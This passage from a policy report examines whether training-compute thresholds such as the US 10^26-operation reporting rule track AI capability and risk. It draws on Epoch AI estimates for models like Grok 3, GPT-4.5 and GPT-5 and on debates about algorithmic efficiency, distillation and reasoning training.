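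The run would have passed the threshold much earlier. At half their theoretical 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 5 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 in 23 days. At 30 per cent of their theoretical speed, they take 39 days. A run that started at the beginning of September would have passed 10^26 by mid-October at either speed.

The run also could not have crossed the threshold after the revocation, even if Musk's announcement was premature. If it had reached exactly 10^26 operations on 20 January, Colossus would have had to sustain about 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second to reach 4.6 × 10^26 by the release four weeks later. That is three-quarters of its theoretical maximum in 8-bit arithmetic and well above its maximum in 16-bit. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent of the theoretical maximum, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*.

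Grok 3 therefore almost certainly passed 10^26 operations while the order was in force, and xAI, an American company, fell under the reporting duty the order described. But the government may not have received a formal report. If xAI received the January 2024 survey, it answered months before it built Colossus, which Musk said took 122 days. Under the proposed quarterly system, a notice due on 15 July 2024 would have covered everything planned until mid-January 2025, so officials would have known about the run seven months before the public saw the model.

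### The models with public estimates

The most detailed public list of very large models, from Epoch AI, dates from mid-2025. It includes 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, and gives numerical estimates for 25 of them. Only two of those estimates, for Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5 × 10^26 operations. In September 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

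| Model | Developer | Estimated training operations | Multiple of the 10^26 threshold | Confidence label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | about 5 × 10^26 | 5 | None given |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 | High-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.64 | Low-precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 | 0.52 | High-precision, but training unfinished |
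| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.38 | High-precision |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI (China) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 0.36 | Low-precision |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance (China) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 0.25 | High-precision |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei (China) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 0.11 | High-precision |

The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is little more than an educated guess. Epoch AI started from an earlier, smaller Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assumed Anthropic had scaled up from there, and arrived at a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations, which is from half to twice the threshold.

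GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as Grok 3, is just as doubtful, because its position below the threshold depends on an estimate from test scores. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses figures of about $200 million for pre-training GPT-4.5 and around $500 million for training Grok 4. If each operation cost the same for both models, GPT-4.5 would have taken about 2 × 10^26 operations, three times the estimate in the list. The article gives these costs only as illustrations, but they would put GPT-4.5 above the threshold.

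According to the same article, GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many tasks because OpenAI had focused on post-training, the stages after pre-training. The researchers also found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute, or about 6 × 10^25 operations by their estimate for GPT-4. Most of the best models were therefore still below the order's threshold two years after Biden signed it, although officials had expected the next generation to cross it.

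One reason was that companies were using their compute for experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says they were using large amounts to find out which training methods work best. A long pre-training run is expensive, so a company has good reason to choose its method first.

Eight models in the mid-2025 list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI was fairly sure that they exceeded 10^25 operations, mostly because they performed well and their developers owned enough chips, but any of them could be above or below 10^26.

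None of the open-weight or Chinese models in the list is above 10^26, though open models had been catching up quickly. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues found that the largest open model was Falcon 180B, at 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Three months later, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which used ten times as much training compute. The highest estimate for a Chinese model was 3.6 × 10^25, for GLM-4-Plus. A Chinese company training in China would not have had to report to BIS, whatever the size of its model.

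China's chip shortage makes runs above the threshold harder but does not rule them out. A November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest. The largest, xAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, so Horinger has the equivalent of about 105,000, slightly more than xAI used for Grok 3. If Huawei can make its chips work together as efficiently as xAI's, the site could train a model with more than 10^26 operations in about a month.

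### How outsiders estimate undisclosed compute

The best evidence comes from developers who publish the size of a model and its training data, or the chips they used and for how long. Grok 3 shows how far hardware alone can take an estimate. With 100,000 chips, a speed of 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, 50 per cent utilisation and 100 days of training (8.64 million seconds):

100,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.5 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 4.3 × 10^26 operations

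At 30 per cent utilisation, the total is still 2.6 × 10^26. Musk's statement can be used as a second check. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 took 3.0 × 10^25 operations, and ten times that is 3.0 × 10^26. The three figures differ by more than half, but all are well above the threshold.

When a company discloses almost nothing about a model, researchers can estimate its training compute from its test scores. For each test, they fit a curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known. They then read off how much compute would normally produce the new model's score, and take the median across all the tests.

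To check the method, Epoch AI applied it to models whose training compute was already known, leaving each one out of the data in turn. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The estimate for Qwen2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 operations instead of the true 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the European threshold. An error of up to 2.2 times in either direction would put GPT-4.5 between 2.9 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

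The method is also becoming less useful. Better training techniques let a new model match an old one with fewer operations, so comparing it with older models tends to overstate its compute. The researchers did not use the method on reasoning models, such as o3, because these models improve their scores by using inference compute to work through a problem at length before answering.

Some estimates depend on a single remark about training cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. For that model's successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI used a similar comment from the company to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 operations. The top of the range is about nine times the bottom and is at the US threshold.

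In its main database, Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is within a factor of three of an estimate labelled "confident", a factor of ten of one labelled "likely" and a factor of 31 of one labelled "speculative". If the Grok 3 estimate is right to within a factor of three, training the model took at least 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because it relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of training. A factor of 31 in either direction gives a range of 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 operations, which includes the order's threshold, although officials wanted the threshold to exclude GPT-4. That range probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because the mid-2025 list gives the GPT-4 estimate the middle label.

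These estimates also differ slightly from the count BIS proposed, because the database records fine-tuning separately from the original model's training compute and BIS would have included both. The difference matters more as post-training grows. In September 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning-focused post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at one per cent of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. A model listed just below 10^26 in the database could easily be above it by BIS's count.

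### The count in late 2026

Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that the number of notable models above 10^26 operations would reach about ten by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI considers a model notable if it is historically significant, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or the best of its time in some respect. Different versions built on the same pre-trained model count as one.

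The researchers first estimated the largest training run in each future year from spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. They assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum roughly as it has been since 2010. They then projected how many notable models would appear each year and counted those above the threshold. In the central scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year.

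They also gave a conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, and an aggressive one, in which it booms. The conservative scenario gives about ten models by the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030, while the aggressive one gives about 80 and 528. The early figures are sensitive to how many companies train models close to the size of the largest, and the historical trend in that number is weak.

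Public estimates identify only three models above the threshold, including Claude Opus 4, which may not have passed it. These could come from just two separate training runs if xAI built Grok 4 from the same pre-trained model as Grok 3. Either count is far below the projection and also below the conservative scenario. But the itemised list stops in mid-2025, and the projection was based on models whose training compute researchers could estimate. Leading developers now publish fewer details, so the public count can stay low while the true number rises.

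The true number is probably much higher than three. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If growth had continued at that rate for the 21 months after Grok 3, the largest run would have used nearly 8 × 10^27 operations, about 15 times the estimate for Grok 4. Either growth has slowed or companies have not disclosed their largest runs. Epoch AI generally adds major releases to its database within two weeks, so the main models are unlikely to be missing simply because nobody has added them yet.

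Companies have enough chips to pass the threshold. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s to 1.7 million during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A tenth of that year-end capacity, running at half its theoretical speed, would reach 10^26 operations in two weeks. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but even if the prediction was right, GPT-6 may not have passed the threshold, because it is uncertain whether GPT-4.5 did.

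Thirty models by January 2027 is still a high figure. If only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI could train such models, each would need to complete six separate runs above the threshold in two years, not counting new versions of the same base model. The conservative figure of ten would require only two each, which seems easy to believe.

### What growth does to a fixed threshold

The projection's timing may be wrong, but average notable models would still eventually reach a fixed threshold. In its central scenario, Epoch AI expects 10^26 operations to be the frontier in 2025 and the average for a notable model in 2030. Raising the threshold tenfold would not help for long, because models above 10^27 operations would appear only about a year later than those above 10^26, and there would be more than 100 of them by 2030.

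This has already happened at the lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which was close to the frontier in 2020. By April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had confirmed 81 models above it, more than 40 of them released in 2023. A year later, Epoch AI counted at least 324 that were probably above it, fewer than half of which were notable. Once a threshold falls well behind the frontier, most of the models above it attract little attention. If 200 notable models exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, as projected, the total could therefore be several times as many.

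The number of companies matters to the agency receiving the reports, as well as the number of models, because five companies with one model each need five sets of questions and follow-up, while one company can describe five models in a single reply. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it expected the number of companies covered to rise over the next few years, but that updates to the technical conditions might limit the increase. Epoch AI did not forecast the number of developers but suggested doing so in later work.

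Falling costs suggest that the number of companies would rise too. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Jack Clark estimated in March 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $104 million. If rental prices kept pace with chip improvements, the same run would cost roughly $10 million by 2030.

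## How well training compute predicts what a model can do

A list of models trained with more than 10^26 operations is useful to a government only if training compute predicts what those models can do. The argument that it does is that more training compute makes a model more capable, a more capable model has more potential for harm, and a developer can work out training compute early and cheaply, before anyone can test the model. Heim and Koessler, who make this argument most fully, add that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below it will usually end up with a weaker model.

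A compute threshold is of little use if training compute predicts capability poorly, however easy operations are to count. Compute could also predict capability well enough for one kind of threshold but not another. A rule that follows the leading models requires compute to rank models correctly at any one time. If a fixed number such as 10^26 is meant to mark the point where dangerous abilities begin, a given amount of compute must produce roughly the same ability year after year, which is a much stronger assumption.

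### What scaling laws predict

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its "loss" measures how little probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one in four, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and if it gave one in two, the loss is about 0.69. The average loss on text the model was not trained on is the standard measure of how well it predicts.

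When researchers train a series of models with more and more compute, average loss falls along a smooth curve. A common form of this "scaling law" is:

loss ≈ E + A × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute and E is the loss that no model can avoid, since text is never fully predictable. Researchers fit the constants A and b to their results. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the avoidable part of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. The next tenfold increase cuts 11 per cent of what is left. The gains are dependable, but each one takes ten times as much compute as the last. The curve also assumes that developers use their compute sensibly. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes, scaling laws also describe the best balance between model size and the amount of data, and a developer who gets this badly wrong can use 10^26 operations to train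 a mediocre model.

Biden's order was concerned with specific dangerous abilities, and specific abilities do not improve as smoothly with compute as loss does. During the development of GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication. Scores then jumped well above chance once training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, according to the same article.

Some researchers think that such jumps are a product of the scoring. If a task has ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent per step it succeeds in 11 per cent of attempts, and at 95 per cent per step in 60 per cent. The underlying skill improves steadily, but a test that credits only finished tasks shows almost no progress and then a jump. Critics usually reply that all-or-nothing tests are often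 the ones that matter, since a nearly correct answer to a sum is still wrong. The dispute matters less than it might seem for choosing a threshold, because even if the skill improves smoothly, an official who wants to know when a model will manage a ten-step attack needs the success rate per step, which a scaling law for loss does not supply.

Training compute predicts average scores across many tests better than it predicts single abilities. Epoch AI describes general capabilities as strongly correlated with training compute and with release date. But training compute has grown over time, so a newer model may be better because of its compute or because of other things developers had learned by then. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that relationship but had to exclude many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, for lack of compute estimates.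 Since o1 owed much of its ability to methods that add little training compute, excluding it probably made the relationship look stronger than it was.

### Hooker's critique

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) argues that compute thresholds lack scientific support and calls the existing ones "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She accepts that scaling has worked, and calls it the "most de-risked tool" for improving a model. It suits quarterly planning, she argues, because building a bigger model is less risky than trying a new idea. But she says the ability a developer gets from each operation keeps changing, and nobody can forecast it well enough to justify a particular threshold.

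Much of her evidence comes from small models that outperform large ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, performed much worse than Llama 3 8B, Command R 35B and Gemma 27B. Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 per cent as many parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years.

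These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because the thresholds count operations, not parameters. Gemma 27B has 15 per cent of Falcon's parameters, but Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^24 operations, and Falcon's was 3.8 × 10^24. Google used more than half as much compute as Falcon's developers, but trained a smaller model on more text. Part of the trend Hooker describes therefore comes from developers learning to balance model size and data, which scaling laws already cover. This doesn't explain all of it, because Gemma 27B still outperformed Falcon with fewer operations.

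Her argument about prediction is stronger. She writes that researchers have shown that scaling laws hold for test loss, but that results for practical tasks are often "murky or inconsistent". Each data point is a whole model, so many published laws rest on fewer than a hundred data points. Some abilities scale predictably, such as code generation, which has done so across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but others are erratic. Researchers are worst at long-range forecasts, which a government needs when it writes a rule that will last for years, whereas a developer planning its next run only needs to forecast one step ahead.

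Hooker also thinks a new architecture, or basic network design, could abruptly change the relationship between compute and ability. Current networks learn common patterns early and then use enormous numbers of operations to learn rare ones, because training minimises the average error and rare examples contribute little to it. A design that learned rare facts efficiently would make any existing threshold irrelevant. This is speculative, but a similar change has happened before. Forecasts based on the methods in use before 2012 would have been useless once deep networks became the standard method for image recognition.

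She also objects that an operation count ignores the other models and tools that a system combines, and what users do after training. A single threshold may cover a multilingual model before an equally capable English-only one, because each language needs extra compute. Fixed cutoffs work for birth weight, she argues, because its distribution hardly changes, but the distribution of training compute is skewed and shifts every year. She would instead give extra scrutiny to the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures. That would keep the workload predictable, but it would select models even in a year when none was dangerous.

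Hooker led research at Cohere, which based its briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, on the essay. Two of the winning models in her examples, Command R and Aya 23, are Cohere's. The company had an interest in the argument, but the leaderboard scores are public and the argument does not depend on them.

Heim and Koessler replied that the essay raised relevant problems but lacked nuance about the purpose of a threshold, because one that triggers closer examination can tolerate more error than one that determines a company's obligations. They also expected efficiency improvements to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually. Two years of data are now available to test that prediction.

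### Algorithmic efficiency

The dispute depends most on how fast better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, and estimates of that rate vary greatly.

By several estimates, the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. A 2024 Epoch AI study found that it halved every eight months, which is about 2.8-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this alongside a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and an estimate of about threefold based on the price of using open models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

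Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on a common capability scale and compares two rates. Over a year, better methods raise capability by 0.297 units at constant compute. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.72) raises it by 0.168 units. A year of better methods is therefore worth

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

times as much compute. The range around this figure runs from no improvement at all to fiftyfold, and another calculation in the same paper, using only models at the frontier of capability, gives about ninefold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the truth is between twofold and fiftyfold, and warns that the guess might change with the day and the breakfast. At the top end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60×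 per Year* estimates 16- to 60-fold. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *The Closing Window* (2026), from August 2026, does not choose between these estimates and reports a range of threefold to sixtyfold.

Suppose that training a certain model took 10^26 operations in October 2023. At a threefold annual improvement, a developer could match it three years later with 10^26 ÷ 3^3, or about 4 × 10^24. Other rates give very different answers:

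| Annual fall in compute needed | Operations needed in October 2026 | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 13% |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4% |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 0.5% |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10^23 | 0.1% |
| Sixtyfold | 4.6 × 10^20 | 0.0005% |

The sixtyfold rate in the last row probably cannot persist for three years, because one A100 chip at full speed would then finish the run in under three weeks. But even a threefold rate would seriously weaken a fixed threshold. At Jack Clark's 2024 prices, the cost of matching the model would fall from about $104 million to under $4 million, and a developer who matched it would have nothing to report.

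A rough check on real models supports threefold a year as a cautious figure. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which came two years later, took a ninth as many and scored higher on Epoch AI's overall measure of capability. A ninefold fall in operations over two years is threefold a year, and the rate for this pair must be higher because Gemma was the better model.

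Estimates differ so much partly because the data are poor. Researchers need each model's compute, capability and date, but companies often hide the compute. Some methods fit a line through only a handful of models. Ho admits that an earlier paper Ho co-wrote assumed all companies were equally efficient at any given time, and that dropping this assumption could cut the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. Researchers also measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catching up with an ability that some model already has, which is easier than reaching it first. Catching up matters for a fixed threshold because the worry is that later developers will reach the same ability with a smaller, unreported run.

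Ho points out that if training efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released nearly six years earlier, although the two have broadly similar designs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Its experiments compared a modern transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that trend held up to 10^23 operations, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. Most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could then have come from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance of model size and data, both of which improve efficiency more in larger runs.

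If that is right, efficiency gains help big developers much more than someone training a small model in a university, which would strengthen the case for compute thresholds. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the result at 10^23 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

More efficient training methods do not by themselves change how models rank, because a company with a hundred times the compute can use the same methods and stay ahead. If more efficient pre-training were the only change, officials might still be able to identify the leading models by lowering the threshold regularly. Epoch AI makes this point in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. *The Closing Window* notes that lowering the threshold would stop being useful once someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer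 chip.

### Better data and distillation

Much of the measured progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Developers now remove duplicates and junk from web text, choose the mixture of subjects carefully, and pay for material aimed at particular skills. A model trained on better data needs fewer operations to learn the same things. Ho thinks better data explain a large part of recent gains, and cites the data company Surge AI's revenue of more than $1 billion as one sign of the effort going into data.

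Distillation uses a strong model, the "teacher", to train a smaller "student". Ordinary pre-training uses only the token that actually came next, but a student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigned to all the alternatives, which provide far more information per token. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the teacher's compute.

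A student model's operation count leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, which contributes to the student's ability. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick alongside a much larger teacher model, Behemoth. Epoch AI estimates that Maverick took 2.2 × 10^24 operations and that the unfinished Behemoth had taken about 24 times as many. A regulator looking only at Maverick's own training compute would consider the model unremarkable. Training on synthetic text has a similar effect. Generating the synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 with GPT-4o, a stronger model, took the equivalent of about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute.

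The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, so such models can be compared with older and larger ones. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. The scores in the rest of this section come from data covering models released up to June 2026.

| Smaller, newer model | Operations | Score | Larger, older model | Operations | Score |
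|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (June 2024) | 4.3 × 10^23 | 119.4 | Claude 2 (July 2023) | 3.9 × 10^24 | 119.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | 2.3 × 10^24 | 131.1 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 2.2 × 10^24 | 133.0 | Llama 3 70B (April 2024) | 7.9 × 10^24 | 122.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.6 | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 |

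The last pair is the most striking, because DeepSeek's model roughly equalled Grok 4 within five months using less than a hundredth of the compute. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but it would have to be a hundred times too high to remove the difference. Test scores can also overstate newer models' abilities, because developers train for the kinds of question that tests contain. Ho thinks this justifies only slightly more scepticism, since models do apply their skills to other work.

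Defenders of thresholds can fairly reply that a student model needs a teacher model, which someone has to train first. If new abilities appear first in large models and smaller ones copy them later, a compute threshold still gives officials early notice of those abilities, though it does not show who will have them a year later.

### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Pre-training took nearly all of a model's training compute until developers began building "reasoning models". OpenAI released a preview of the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024.

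Developers build such a model by applying reinforcement learning to a pre-trained one, using many problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model learns to break problems into parts, notice mistakes and try another approach. A modest number of extra operations can achieve so much because pre-training has already given the model most of the knowledge it needs, and the later stage teaches it to use that knowledge.

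Epoch AI compares o1 with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it on. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77 per cent. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, the scores were 50 and 95 per cent. o1's reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Epoch AI judges that the same amount of additional pre-training would have made almost no difference. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from about 10 per cent to 71 per cent, using a fifth of its base model's compute.

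A threshold counts all these operations equally. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 9 × 10^24 to train it to reason. The total is 9.9 × 10^25, just below the order's threshold, but the reasoning training may have improved the model's ability to solve hard problems more than the pre-training did.

Reasoning models also use more inference compute, because they write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Users can improve a model's results further by asking for longer reasoning or several attempts. If a model solves a problem in 20 per cent of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution, ten independent attempts will include at least one success 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8^10). Repeated attempts suit software attacks, because an attacker can usually tell whether an exploit has worked. They help much less when nobody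 can check the answers quickly.

This computation isn't part of training, so it doesn't count towards the threshold. Giving a model web search, a place to run code or a book to consult doesn't count either. Hooker cites an estimate that such techniques produce gains of 5 to 20 times "base level post-training performance". Heim and Koessler interpret the same range as the equivalent of multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. That must be right, since a model that scores 50 per cent on a test cannot improve its score twentyfold. On that reading, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10^26, but the order would have counted only the 10^25 operations.

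Pre-training still matters for reasoning models, because reasoning methods work well only on a strong base model. These methods may also raise total training compute again. Developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every few months while it was a few per cent of the total, but once it is half, another tenfold increase would make the whole training run more than five times as large. Developers would then pass compute thresholds because of the compute used for reinforcement learning rather than pre-training, if the rules count that compute.

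### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, although Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute. At the index's usual pace, a gap of that size equals nearly eleven months of progress.

Epoch AI's figures did not always show GPT-5 using less training compute than GPT-4.5. Its mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, almost the same as the current estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Epoch AI has since raised its GPT-4.5 estimate to 3.8 × 10^26, which is above the order's threshold and nearly six times the GPT-5 figure. It labels the GPT-5 estimate "speculative", meaning the true value could be up to 31 times higher or lower, and the new GPT-4.5 estimate "likely", meaning up to ten times higher or lower. If the two errors were independent and evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the chance that GPT-5 used less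 would be about three in four. Epoch AI is more confident than that, so it must be relying on its other evidence about how OpenAI worked.

Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to refine could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to refine. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but experiments on a large model are slow and expensive, suitable training problems were scarce, and it faced pressure from competitors. Improving a smaller model as much as possible was quicker.

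GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as a rough projection from its extra compute predicted, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* by the blogger tmychow. The model had disappointed many people, some of whom took it as proof that scaling had stopped working. The projection extended the trend across eight Llama 3 models, which Meta had trained within eight months by similar methods and which ranged from one billion to 405 billion parameters. It assumed that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's current figures imply 18 times, which would make the result somewhat less impressive. Even so, more compute clearly made the model more capable, although OpenAI found a cheaper way to achieve such gains.

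These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. On that estimate, a measure of the company's total research spending would have ranked GPT-5, the better model, above GPT-4.5, while the order's measure, which applied to one model at a time, would have ranked it below.

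### Do the most capable models still use the most compute?

The standard reply to Hooker is that exceptions among small models do not matter if the best models are still the largest. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that smaller models sometimes win but holds that frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". A Lawfare article makes the same observation about notable systems from AlphaGo to GPT-4. This fits the period up to 2023 well. GPT-4 was then both the largest known model and the best, and it stayed first on the index for about a year.

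It did not describe early 2025. Four well-known models came out between 20 January and 27 February of that year, so differences in date can explain very little:

| Model | Estimated training operations | Score | Epoch AI's range for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.7 | 137.6–144.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.8 | 139.3–147.1 |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.1 | 137.0–143.6 |
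| GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.6 | 135.3–143.0 |

The four models' compute varies by more than a hundredfold but their scores by only about four points, and the two models trained with the most compute scored lowest. The score ranges overlap, so the smaller models may not have been better, but a regulator who ranked the four by compute would have learned nothing about their general ability. The obvious explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reasoning training and GPT-4.5 did not. That summer, GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 (150.0 to 147.1) with about an eighth of the estimated compute. If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, the best model of August 2025 would not have been reportable under the order.

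The evidence for 2026 is harder to interpret because Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for the two models with the highest scores in the data up to June, GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3) and Claude Fable 5 (161.0). Grok 4's training run is still the largest that Epoch AI knows of, yet more than a dozen later models score higher than Grok 4. Either some of those models used more compute than Grok 4 without outsiders knowing, or the model with the largest training run has not been the best one for over a year.

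There are hints that companies have returned to larger training runs. A LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 probably used 1.3 × 10^27 operations and suggests that GPT-5.5 may have used as much. These are one commentator's guesses, but they fit Epoch AI's expectation that companies would go back to larger runs once they had learned to use reinforcement learning at scale. They would also fit the scores of two models from April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a day before DeepSeek released V4-Pro. GPT-5.5 scored 158.6, and V4-Pro, which used an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations, scored 149.7. If the guess about GPT-5.5 is right, it used 134 times as much compute as V4-Pro and scored about nine points higher, a lead equal to between seven and eight months of progress.

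So the reply to Hooker may well be true again at the top, where companies combine the newest methods with the most chips, but outsiders cannot confirm it because those companies no longer disclose enough. Below the top, it is a poor guide. DeepSeek almost exactly matched GPT-5's score eight months after GPT-5's release, with a training run less than a tenth of the order's reporting threshold. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that frontier abilities reach open models small enough to run on a personal computer in less than a year.

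## Compute as a measure of danger and as a first filter

Even if training compute predicted capability perfectly, the most capable model would not always be the most dangerous. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. A model's abilities affect both, but so do its users and the defences they meet. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because compute correlates only imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk.

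Heim and Koessler nonetheless defend compute thresholds as a way to choose which models officials should examine first. Even defenders of the 10^26-operation threshold don't think it measures danger well, so much of the dispute is about what should happen to a model that passes it.

### Why capability is not the same as danger

The risk from a model can vary widely even when its capability stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a model raises an amateur's chance of producing a working pathogen from 0.1 per cent per attempt to 1 per cent. If ten people try each year, the model adds 0.09 expected successes a year, or one every 11 years. If the developer publishes the weights and 1,000 people try each year, it adds nine a year. If only ten people try, safeguards stop the model from helping in 95 per cent of attempts, and DNA suppliers refuse nine in ten of the orders that the attackers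 need, the model adds one expected success in about 2,200 years, which is 20,000 times less risk than when the weights are published.

The danger also depends on the attackers' skill. Instructions that would greatly improve an amateur's chances may be of little use to a trained virologist. The virologist may gain much more from a design tool that an amateur cannot operate.

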